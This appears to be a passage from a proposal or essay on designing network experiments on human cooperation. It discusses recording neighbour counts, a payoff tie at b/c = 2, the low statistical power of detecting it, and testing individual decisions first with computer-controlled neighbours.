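- show each participant the total earnings of every neighbour, since nobody can copy earnings they don't see
- record each person's choice, previous choice, number of cooperating neighbours and displayed earnings in every round
- use several independent groups at each payoff and treat the group, not the single decision, as the unit of analysis

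The records of neighbour counts are essential. The payoff tie at b/c = 2 requires a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours next to a defector whose only cooperating neighbour is that cooperator. If 30% of people cooperate at random, only about 1% of links between a cooperator and a defector meet this condition. Without the records, finding no change in cooperation at b/c = 2 could mean either that people ignore payoff ties or that this tie rarely occurred.

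The effect would probably also be small. If people's choices were as noisy, relative to the cost of cooperating, as those of the students in the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, raising the ratio from 1.7 to 2.3 would increase the defector's chance of copying the cooperator only from about 48% to 52%. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 3,000 independent comparisons of exactly this kind at each ratio, far more than a few sessions could supply.

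It would therefore make sense to test individual decisions first. Computer-controlled neighbours, like those Suri and Watts used, could put a participant in the required position in every round. Their actions would stay the same while b/c moved from one side of the tie to the other. If people's choices don't change there, a full network experiment is unlikely to find a step in cooperation.
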